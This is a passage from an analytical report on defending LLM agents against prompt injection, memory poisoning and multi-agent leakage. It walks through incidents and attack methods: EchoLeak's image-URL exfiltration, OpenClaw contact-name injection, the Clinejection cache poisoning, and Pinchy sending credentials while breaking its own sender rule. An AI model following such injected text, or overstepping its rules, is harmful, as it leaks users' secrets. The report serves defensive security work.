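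Labels are most useful after an attack. When Motwani withdrew the hostile documents at the end of each run, undefended agents still had 67 to 93 percent of the planted items they had saved, because their notes didn't record the source. With labels, none remained. An operator that wants to use its contact log for recalls therefore needs to label memories too. But the labels covered whole sessions, so a recall would also have deleted genuine facts from the same session, and the experiment didn't measure how many.

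Motwani's planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defense. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) tested a wider range of attacks on a system that fixes each memory's level of authority when the agent writes it. Four previously published attacks got undefended agents to act 38 percent of the time but failed in all 1,152 attempts against this system. Another defense, which looked for conflicts with known records, did nothing to stop agents from sending data to an attacker's address, because a new address did not conflict with any existing record.

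### When a summary replaces the user's words

An agent can lose track of who said what even within one session. When its context is nearly full, software has a model summarize the earlier part, and the agent continues from the summary, a process called compaction. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user.

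This affects defenses such as Progent, which uses the user's request to decide what an agent may do. Fei and colleagues had Progent set new rules for each request, because rules fixed at the start prevented agents from completing most later tasks. After compaction, Progent treated the summary as the user's request. Attacks it had blocked before compaction then succeeded in 31 of 100 cases, compared with 33 of 100 against an agent with no defense.

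In another test, the user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which listed a different account but contained no instruction to use it. After compaction reduced the conversation to a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91 percent of cases, or 59 percent when a stronger model derived them. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed it. A newer agent acting on the permissions derived from the summary paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

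A better summary would not reliably solve this. Recent models flagged injected instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely flagged a false account number presented as ordinary data. Fei and colleagues proved why. Let *p*_L be the probability that a check allows a value from a legitimate record, and *p*_A the probability that it allows one from an attacker's record. If the check sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote it, then

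*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV.

The total variation distance (TV) measures how well anyone could tell forged notices from real ones, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If the two look exactly alike, TV is 0, and a check that allows 95 percent of real account changes also allows 95 percent of forged ones.

The remedy is to give the agent the summary but derive its permissions only from the user's original messages. Software authenticates each message when it arrives and keeps it word for word through compaction. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the agent gets no permissions, so an attacker can stall the agent but can't widen its permissions. In 40 attacked runs, no attack succeeded while the agent worked from the summary. The agent completed 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 27 when nothing had been compacted. OpenAI made a related change in October 2026, when it stopped Codex's action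 reviewer from treating summaries as the user's words.

The purchasing manager might write that the maximum price is confidential, and a supplier might later say in an email that approved suppliers may see budgets. A summary could then list both statements under the manager's name. Authenticated messages would preserve the manager's rule, but they would not help if the manager had told the agent to follow whatever terms the supplier's contract contained, because the supplier would have written the terms the agent follows. The summary also needs the secrecy labels of everything it summarizes, or the $50 maximum would lose its protection the first time the agent compacts its memory.

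### How secrets move through a group

A company can keep each instance's context short by dividing the work among several instances, but the instances then have to exchange messages. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested how the pattern of connections between agents affects what leaks. One agent in a group of four to six received a document with invented personal details. Another was instructed to collect such details, supposedly because the group's task required them. The remaining agents cooperated. In each of up to ten rounds, every agent read the latest messages from the agents connected to it and then wrote its own. The table shows the share of private details that the attacking agent obtained in groups of six, averaged over different positions.

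| Shape | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (everyone connected) | 25.3% | 18.7% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Star with an outer ring | 23.6% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Star | 23.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Circle | 17.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Tree | 15.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| Chain | 13.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

For Llama and DeepSeek, the complete network leaked the most and the chain the least. Liu and colleagues see broadly the same pattern in the two GPT models, but the evidence is weak because the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and for GPT-4o mini the tree leaked the most.

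The distance between two agents seems to matter more than the shape of the network. With Llama, when the agent holding the document was at one end of a chain, its neighbor obtained 21.8 percent of the details. Agents two, three, four and five steps away obtained 13.5, 6.4, 3.5 and 1.3 percent, respectively. Neighbors in a chain leaked to each other about as much as any pair in the complete network, so extra connections increased leakage mainly by shortening the distances between agents.

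Each extra step cut the leak by only about half. If every step had passed on a random 21.8 percent of what it received, 4.8 percent would have traveled two steps. Some details probably pass easily at every step while others hardly move. Dates, times and places leaked most, names much less, and identifiers such as Social Security numbers almost never. A maximum price is more like a date than a Social Security number, because the number 50 doesn't look private.

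Most of what leaked did so in the first three rounds, so a cap of ten rounds would have achieved little.

The experiments used small groups of older models and made-up secrets, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much current models would leak. The effect of distance is more likely to hold for current models, because an agent can only repeat information that has reached it.

In the star network, the central agent and an outer one leaked 26 to 31 percent of the details to each other, while two outer agents leaked 13 percent. Linking neighboring outer agents directly raised their leakage to 25 percent, though this varied widely between runs. The manufacturer has one instance reading each supplier's mail and a central one comparing quotes, so it should keep its maximum price out of the central instance and avoid direct links between the mail readers. A notes file shared by all the instances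 would link each one to every other, turning the star into a complete network.

### A path to an instance that reads no mail

The attacker in that experiment was a member of the group, but an outsider can gain the same position by influencing any member that reads mail. Suppose six instances each read one supplier's mail, a seventh compares the quotes, and an eighth, which receives no mail, knows the $50 limit and approves offers. Supplier C falsely says in its quote that the purchasing manager has agreed to confirm price ranges in advance.

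1. The instance reading C's mail reports a price of $47, delivery in three weeks, and the manager's agreement to confirm price ranges.
2. The comparing instance includes this in its own report but leaves out that the claim came from C.
3. The eighth instance, which now has a colleague's word for the manager's decision, answers that anything up to $50 is acceptable.
4. The comparing instance passes the answer on, and the instance that reads C's mail puts it in a reply to C.

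The eighth instance read nothing that C wrote, and none of the eight received an obvious instruction to leak anything. A fixed format for the mail reader's report would stop the false claim at the first step. The gateway's secrecy marks would block the reply to C at the last step.

### How false claims and opinions spread

A second study, *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026), tested whether honest agents pass on misleading claims in this way. Twelve agents, all running the small model Qwen3-4B, researched, checked and published short briefings. An outside agent gave one of the researchers three misleading reports from a single source. On average, 40 percent of the other eleven agents then certified a claim without proper support or requested an action nobody had approved. The attack can't account for all of these failures, because the agents also made mistakes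 without one. Only 38 of 70 groups with clean material met the original standard for completing the task safely.

Correcting the source afterwards did not fully undo the damage. When every agent received a warning about the source, 14.4 percent of their decisions were still invalid. When the warning also listed the later reports that had relied on the source, that fell to 8.1 percent, and agents repaired 36 of 63 faulty reports, up from 16. Operators therefore need to record which earlier notes and reports each one drew on, as well as who read the original.

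Clearing an agent's conversation after the correction was not shown to help. Agents with a fresh context made the right decision in 47.5 percent of cases, and those that kept their history did so in 51.7 percent. The old conversation may have contained useful information as well as the false claim. In every misleading case, the agents responsible for the final decision also kept requesting an unapproved release, even after reminders about their permissions. A gateway outside the model blocked all these requests.

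Influence can also spread without anyone passing on a specific false claim. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes 4,400 simulations in which one or two agents tried to change the views of 16 to 41 others on policy questions. The researchers scored the other agents' views from 0 to 1 after each of ten rounds. With two persuaders on opposite sides, about 50 direct messages from one of them were associated with a total shift of 0.16 to 0.32 toward that side. Messages relayed by other agents usually had a much smaller effect. But for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a relayed message from the opposing persuader moved views about as much as a direct one.

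More connections did not always mean more influence. With a single persuader, 22 to 52 percent of agents in the densest network moved toward the persuader's position, compared with 69 to 83 percent in the sparser networks. With two persuaders, more agents moved toward the first persuader's position in the densest network than in the sparser ones. The networks also differed in other ways, so density may not be the cause.

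The agents rarely mentioned that their views were changing. Only about one message in eight showed a softer position, and 0.18 percent showed an outright reversal. A manager who read the purchasing instances' messages could therefore miss a gradual shift toward one supplier's view that motor prices were about to rise. The company might then pay too much, even though no secret had leaked. However, changing an opinion about policy differs from deciding to reveal a price, and none of these simulations tested whether agents could persuade one another to reveal a secret.

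### When spread sustains itself

An instruction that makes agents pass it on will die out if each affected instance passes it to fewer than one other on average. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) shows with a calculated example that links between different kinds of agent can push this average above one. Suppose each affected mail reader passes an instruction to an average of 0.5 other readers and 0.6 buying agents, and each affected buying agent passes it to 0.5 other buyers and 0.6 readers. Each affected agent then passes it to 1.1 new instances on average, so it keeps spreading. Cutting the links between the two groups lowers the average to 0.5, and the instruction dies out.

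Discarding instances can also stop the spread if nothing they wrote is kept. Matsuoka summarizes an experiment in which a hostile message got agents to save it in their startup files, so it survived restarts and reached other agents. Warnings in the prompt reduced the attack's success rate from 65 to 37 percent at best. When each agent ran in a disposable sandbox where it couldn't change those files, the full chain of infection never occurred.

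## What deployed systems and incidents show

In most experiments, researchers set up the agents themselves. A commercial product comes with its vendor's defenses, and an attacker has to get past all of them. Many public reports about such products describe demonstrations, in which researchers find a flaw, tell the vendor and publish after the vendor fixes it. Others describe attacks with victims. Both kinds of report can show which control was missing or failed, but only reports of attacks with victims are evidence of what attackers do.

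### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office programs, can read any mail or file that its user can read. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of that data by sending the user a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyzes how the attack worked.

The email sat in the mailbox until the user asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot then retrieved the email along with internal files and followed the email's instructions. It wrote confidential details into the web address of an image and included the image in its answer. The program displaying the answer loaded the image without the user clicking on anything, and this sent the address, including the confidential details, to the attacker's server. Microsoft had three controls that should have prevented this.

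| Control | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for injected instructions in incoming text | The email read like an ordinary request to a human colleague |
| A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers | The answer used a less common way of writing a link, which the filter didn't recognize |
| A browser rule that loaded images only from approved sites | The image address pointed to an approved Microsoft Teams service, which fetched the attacker's address itself |

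The browser rule was the kind of outside check recommended in information-flow theory. It failed because one approved site would forward requests to unapproved ones. An operator who approves a destination for an agent's output therefore needs to know where that destination can forward it.

Copilot had no control that kept an outsider's email out of a context with internal files. Microsoft's fixes reportedly included an option to exclude such email in some situations, which limits Copilot's exposure to untrusted parties. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot may ignore relevant information when this option is used.

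Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025, about four months after Aim Security discovered it, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a real-world exploit because it worked on a product that businesses were using, but it remains a demonstration with no known victim. The lack of user complaints is weak evidence that there were no victims, because the attack email told Copilot not to mention the email, and a victim would have seen at most a broken image.

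### OpenClaw and text that looked like the user's own

OpenClaw is a popular agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat services such as WhatsApp. It can open files and run commands. When it reads a web page, it wraps the text in a marker that labels it as untrusted. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes a kind of input that did not get this marker. When a user forwarded somebody's contact details to the agent, OpenClaw inserted the name and number directly into the user's message, between angle brackets.

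Imperva's researcher, Yohann Sillam, made a contact whose name included a closing angle bracket followed by an instruction, so the instruction appeared in the model's input as if the user had written it. He put 65 spaces after the visible part of the name to push the rest off the screen. An attacker would still have to get the victim to forward the contact to the agent, for example by suggesting that the agent look up the person's business. In Imperva's tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent downloaded and ran the researchers' script. The same trick worked with an electronic business card and the label on a map location.

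The same kind of instruction failed when it was hidden in a picture. Imperva thinks developers have trained models against hidden text in pictures because researchers have reported it often, while instructions in contact details are unfamiliar. If so, a test that uses only well-known attacks will make an agent look safer than it is.

This was also a demonstration, and the script only created an empty file. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.23 by moving names and labels to a separate channel for untrusted information. This identifies the text's source, but the model still reads the text, so the protection depends on the model's judgment. Imperva saw similar flaws in other assistants. An operator who counts or labels contacts has to include every field an outsider can fill in. For the purchasing agent, that could be the file name of a quote, the supplier's company name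 or the location in a meeting invitation.

In June 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported another weakness that matters more for contact limits. OpenClaw's connections to Slack, Discord, Microsoft Teams and two other chat services let users restrict who could instruct the agent. But at startup, the software looked up the approved people by display name, which anyone could change, so a stranger could get onto the list by taking an approved person's name. The developers have since fixed this too. A manufacturer that accepts mail only from six suppliers would have the same problem if it recognized them by the name in the "from" line.

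### An agent that ignored its rule about strangers

Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) tested OpenClaw with deceptive emails that contained no hidden text. The security company gave an agent called Pinchy a mailbox full of invented business mail, including fake passwords and customer records. It then wrote to the agent from an outside Gmail address, posing as "Dan," a team lead who needed access to a test system during an emergency. Pinchy found the credentials and sent them to that address. In another test, Pinchy answered a casual request for the week's customer list by sending the details of 247 invented companies.

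Pinchy failed both tests even when its instructions told it to verify senders before acting on their requests. After sending the credentials, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it had broken this rule. It was much better at spotting technical tricks. When Varonis asked it to sign in to a fake timesheet application, it checked where the application would send its data and stopped.

Varonis reports only whether the agent passed each scenario, not how often it passed in repeated runs, so the results don't give a per-contact success rate. But they show that a written rule can fail against a plausible request. The agent had no check outside the model on who would receive the credentials. Varonis recommends holding an agent's first message to any new address until a person approves it, and letting the source of a request determine which data the agent can reach. The second recommendation is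 similar to the rule that David C reported from Willison and Bista.

Holding the first message would have stopped the reply to Dan. It would do little to protect the manufacturer's maximum price, because the agent writes to its suppliers every week.

### The theft of Cline's publishing credentials

The developers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, used a Claude-based agent to sort the bug reports that people filed on GitHub. On February 9, 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan published a way to take over that agent. Eight days later, somebody used the same flaw against Cline, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

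The attacker put an instruction in the title of an issue, and the agent carried it out. The AI Incident Database reports that the attacker then reached Cline's publishing credentials by poisoning a cache, storage that automated jobs share to avoid repeating work. A job with little access can plant files in a cache that affect a later job with more access. The attacker used a stolen token, which works like a password, to publish an altered version of Cline on npm, a public library of software packages. This version also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer.

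Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says that the altered version appeared at 3:26 a.m. and that the company had replaced it and revoked the token by 11:23. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times, according to the account quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The number of machines may be lower than that headline suggests, since one machine can download a package more than once. Cline pointed out that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and found no evidence that the attacker had obtained users' data. The investigation *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reasonably objected to the company's low severity rating, since whoever could publish that version could have published a harmful one.

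Several controls were missing or failed. Anyone with a GitHub account could write to the agent, and a contact limit would have been awkward because the agent's job was to read reports from the public. Marking the agent's output as untrusted might have kept it out of the job that published releases. Instead, the shared cache connected the two, much as shared code connected the CIA's two communication systems in China. The token still worked eight days after Khan had publicly described how to steal it.

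The attacker may not have needed much skill because, according to the same investigation, they found Khan's test attack in public before Khan published the full explanation, and reused it. Operators can't assume an attack is harmless just because only researchers have used it so far.

Other reports suggest that interest in such attacks is growing. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents, including Claude for Chrome, in four ways within ten days. These were demonstrations, but the next month *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

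Legitimate companies also send such instructions. In December, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that the Chinese cloud provider would stop sending agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba had used the prompts to combat abuse of its services. The report doesn't prove that any agent answered them, but many companies would readily put a large cloud provider on a list of approved sources.

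### Leaks without an attacker

Some of the largest reported leaks involved no manipulation. In September, *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reported that coding agents had put more than 13,000 images in public repositories. Some showed customer records or unreleased features. In November, *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) described a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant collected all of the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords, and leaked passwords still in use.

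Limiting contact with untrusted parties would not have prevented either leak. Need-to-know access rules could have kept the passwords away from the assistant, and a check on outbound channels could have stopped images from reaching public repositories.

The difference between the 343 firms and the single company in the Cline case mostly reflects which leaks are easier to find, so it doesn't show that manipulation causes a tiny share of leaks. Anyone can search public repositories for misplaced screenshots, but a secret stolen by manipulation usually goes to one person, who has good reason to keep quiet.

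### Lockdown Mode and other vendor controls

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode in February 2026. According to Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the company at first limited it to plans for organizations, such as ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI began offering the mode to personal accounts, including free ones, in June.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts outgoing requests but doesn't keep hostile text out of the context, according to OpenAI's help page for the setting. An advantage of restricting requests is that it doesn't depend on recognizing the attack. For instance, ChatGPT doesn't retrieve images from the web in this mode, which closes the kind of channel that EchoLeak used.

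Users give up a lot in return. They can browse only saved copies of web pages, which may be out of date, and ChatGPT can't download files for analysis. The mode turns off agent mode and deep research, a feature that prepares long reports from many sources. On personal and small-business accounts, it also blocks live access and changes to outside services where these conflict with its protections.

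A purchasing manager could still upload six quotes and ask ChatGPT which was best, but ChatGPT couldn't negotiate with the suppliers. The company's maximum price would be safer mainly because the agent no longer did the negotiating. A hidden instruction in a supplier's quote could still distort the comparison.

A user can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, apparently even one that has already read hostile text. Meta's design rule includes a more cautious example, in which a session that changes configuration can't change back. Lockdown Mode also leaves ChatGPT's memory on, so an instruction saved during a locked chat might take effect in a later, unlocked one, although users can control memory separately. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps its network access in Lockdown Mode. In workspaces that an organization manages, administrators decide which outside applications remain available.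 OpenAI advises them not to let an application make changes unless they are sure an attacker couldn't see the result.

The help page gives no figures for how many people use Lockdown Mode or how many thefts it has prevented. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, wrote that it "looks really good to me," but he was judging the design. Comparing thefts among users with and without the mode wouldn't reliably show how well it works, because people with valuable secrets are more likely both to turn it on and to attract attackers. OpenAI could learn more by running the same attacks on the same tasks with the mode on and off, then counting the secrets leaked and the tasks ChatGPT could no longer do.

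According to its announcement, OpenAI also puts "Elevated Risk" labels on some features in ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser. The labels warn users and leave them to decide what to do.

Other controls restrict individual features instead of a whole account. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, lists several that developers already offer. Some agents can browse while logged out, so they have no access to the user's accounts. Some systems let a user grant one-time access to sensitive information. Others stop an agent from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already in a public index. This last control helps, but an attacker who got 26 pages indexed in advance, one for each letter, could still learn a name from the order in which the agent visits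 them, as in the attack on Claude's web tool.

### What official and expert bodies advise

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate et al., 2026) says that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data.

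Taken literally, this rules out many of the agents discussed so far, including any that handle passwords or government secrets. It is also hard to reconcile with what the US government was doing. In the same month, its War Department, which includes the National Security Agency, announced agreements to put AI on classified networks. An assistant that only answers questions might not count as an agent, but the department's general platform already had hundreds of thousands of agents. CISA (2026) omitted the sentence about non-sensitive tasks from the main recommendations in its own announcement but kept the warning about broad access.

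The agencies seem to regard the restriction as temporary. They advise organizations to begin with low-risk tasks and to put containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate encouraged organizations to keep adopting AI for cyber defense, starting with lower-risk uses before expanding. In August, the directorate repeated the advice to individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, after an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfill its user's request. None of this advice includes a test for when an agent is ready for sensitive work.

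To apply least privilege, the guidance recommends that organizations "limit privileges of AI agents to the minimum required" for the task and check permissions at each request, not only when the agent starts. In one of its invented scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to the company's email, contracts and financial systems and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

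The advice on untrusted input is less demanding: "LLM agents should consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions." This leaves the decision to the model, which is the part an attacker can manipulate. Stricter passages recommend filtering inputs, separating agents by function and requiring a person's approval before data leaves the network. The organization, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

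In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum accepts that agents will handle sensitive data. It says that "robust agent security should not rely on detection alone" and recommends fixed limits outside the model. For riskier uses, it suggests preventing an agent from having all three parts of the lethal trifecta. For example, an email agent could read mail only from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox or write only to approved recipients. The first of these is a contact limit, which the proposals to treat AI systems as insiders didn't recommend. The Forum also warns that restricting an agent's scope may make it less useful, and tells companies to weigh security against usefulness.

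That advice is reasonable but does little to help a company decide how much risk to accept. The forum's members also sell agents, so they have an interest in leaving that decision to the customer.

The AI Now Institute, a research organization, takes the opposite position. Its researchers asked coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to check outside software for security problems, a use that vendors advertise. Instructions hidden in the software got the agents to run malicious code on the user's computer. The institute concluded that agents are unfit for national security and other safety-critical work, including cyber defense, and that limiting their autonomy won't fully solve the problem. It advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data and can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. It would also exclude an agent whose output informs security decisions.

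This is stricter than Meta's Rule of Two, which would allow some of these agents if they could neither change anything nor communicate externally. It also conflicts directly with the Australian agency's encouragement of AI in cyber defense. The bodies disagree about human approval too. The six agencies consider it an important control, the Frontier Model Forum worries that people who click through requests create an illusion of oversight, and AI Now says human approval is not enough. The experiment in which human reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands supports the skeptics, at least where people must approve many requests.

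AI Now's claim that a model can't reliably separate data from instructions is well supported. But its demonstration used products with the usual defenses, so it doesn't show that every design must fail. In the tests of separated designs, software outside the model blocked most or all attacks, though the agents completed fewer tasks. Those tests were small and used simulated offices, and nobody has shown that such a design would withstand a foreign intelligence service for years. AI Now's caution therefore seems justified for classified work, at least for now. A company buying motors that was equally cautious would give up a useful agent to avoid losing perhaps $10,000.

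Advice on protecting AI companies' own secrets assumes a stronger attacker. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five security levels for a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The highest, SL5, is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND's proposals for reaching it include isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave them. Slowing data transfer works well for weights because the files are enormous. It wouldn't protect an algorithmic insight, meaning an idea about how to train a better model, because such an insight is short, like the manufacturer's $50 limit, and a researcher or an agent could explain it in a few sentences. Companies have to protect it mainly by restricting who knows it and what those people and agents can send out.

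### Missing counts and silent victims

Operators can't estimate from these incident reports how likely a theft is, because none of them gives how many agents were in use, how many hostile messages they received and how many of those messages succeeded. The six agencies acknowledge that information about threats to agents is still developing and that industry reports concentrate on the misuse of AI platforms. They also warn that current evaluations only partly reflect real conditions.

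Suppose 100,000 agents each receive one hostile message a year and one message in 1,000 succeeds, resulting in 100 thefts. If victims noticed and disclosed one theft in 50, the public would hear of two. The public would also hear of two if only two thefts had occurred and both were disclosed.

Some thefts of secrets from AI agents probably go unreported. EchoLeak's email contained an instruction for Copilot to conceal its source, and in the agencies' purchasing scenario the logs look legitimate. Cline's users learned of the theft after the attacker published a package that anyone could inspect. If the attacker had copied a secret and done nothing visible with it, there might have been no incident to record. Companies also choose how to describe what happened, so a database that relies on their accounts may class the same event as a theft or as an "unauthorized publication."

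Demonstrations have a different bias, because researchers look for attacks that work and security companies have products to sell. Imperva and Varonis did report some failed attacks, but neither set out to measure how often ordinary attackers succeed.

A supplier that learned the purchasing agent's maximum price would leave even less evidence. It would quote $49.90, the agent would accept because the price was within its limit, and the manager would probably record a successful purchase.
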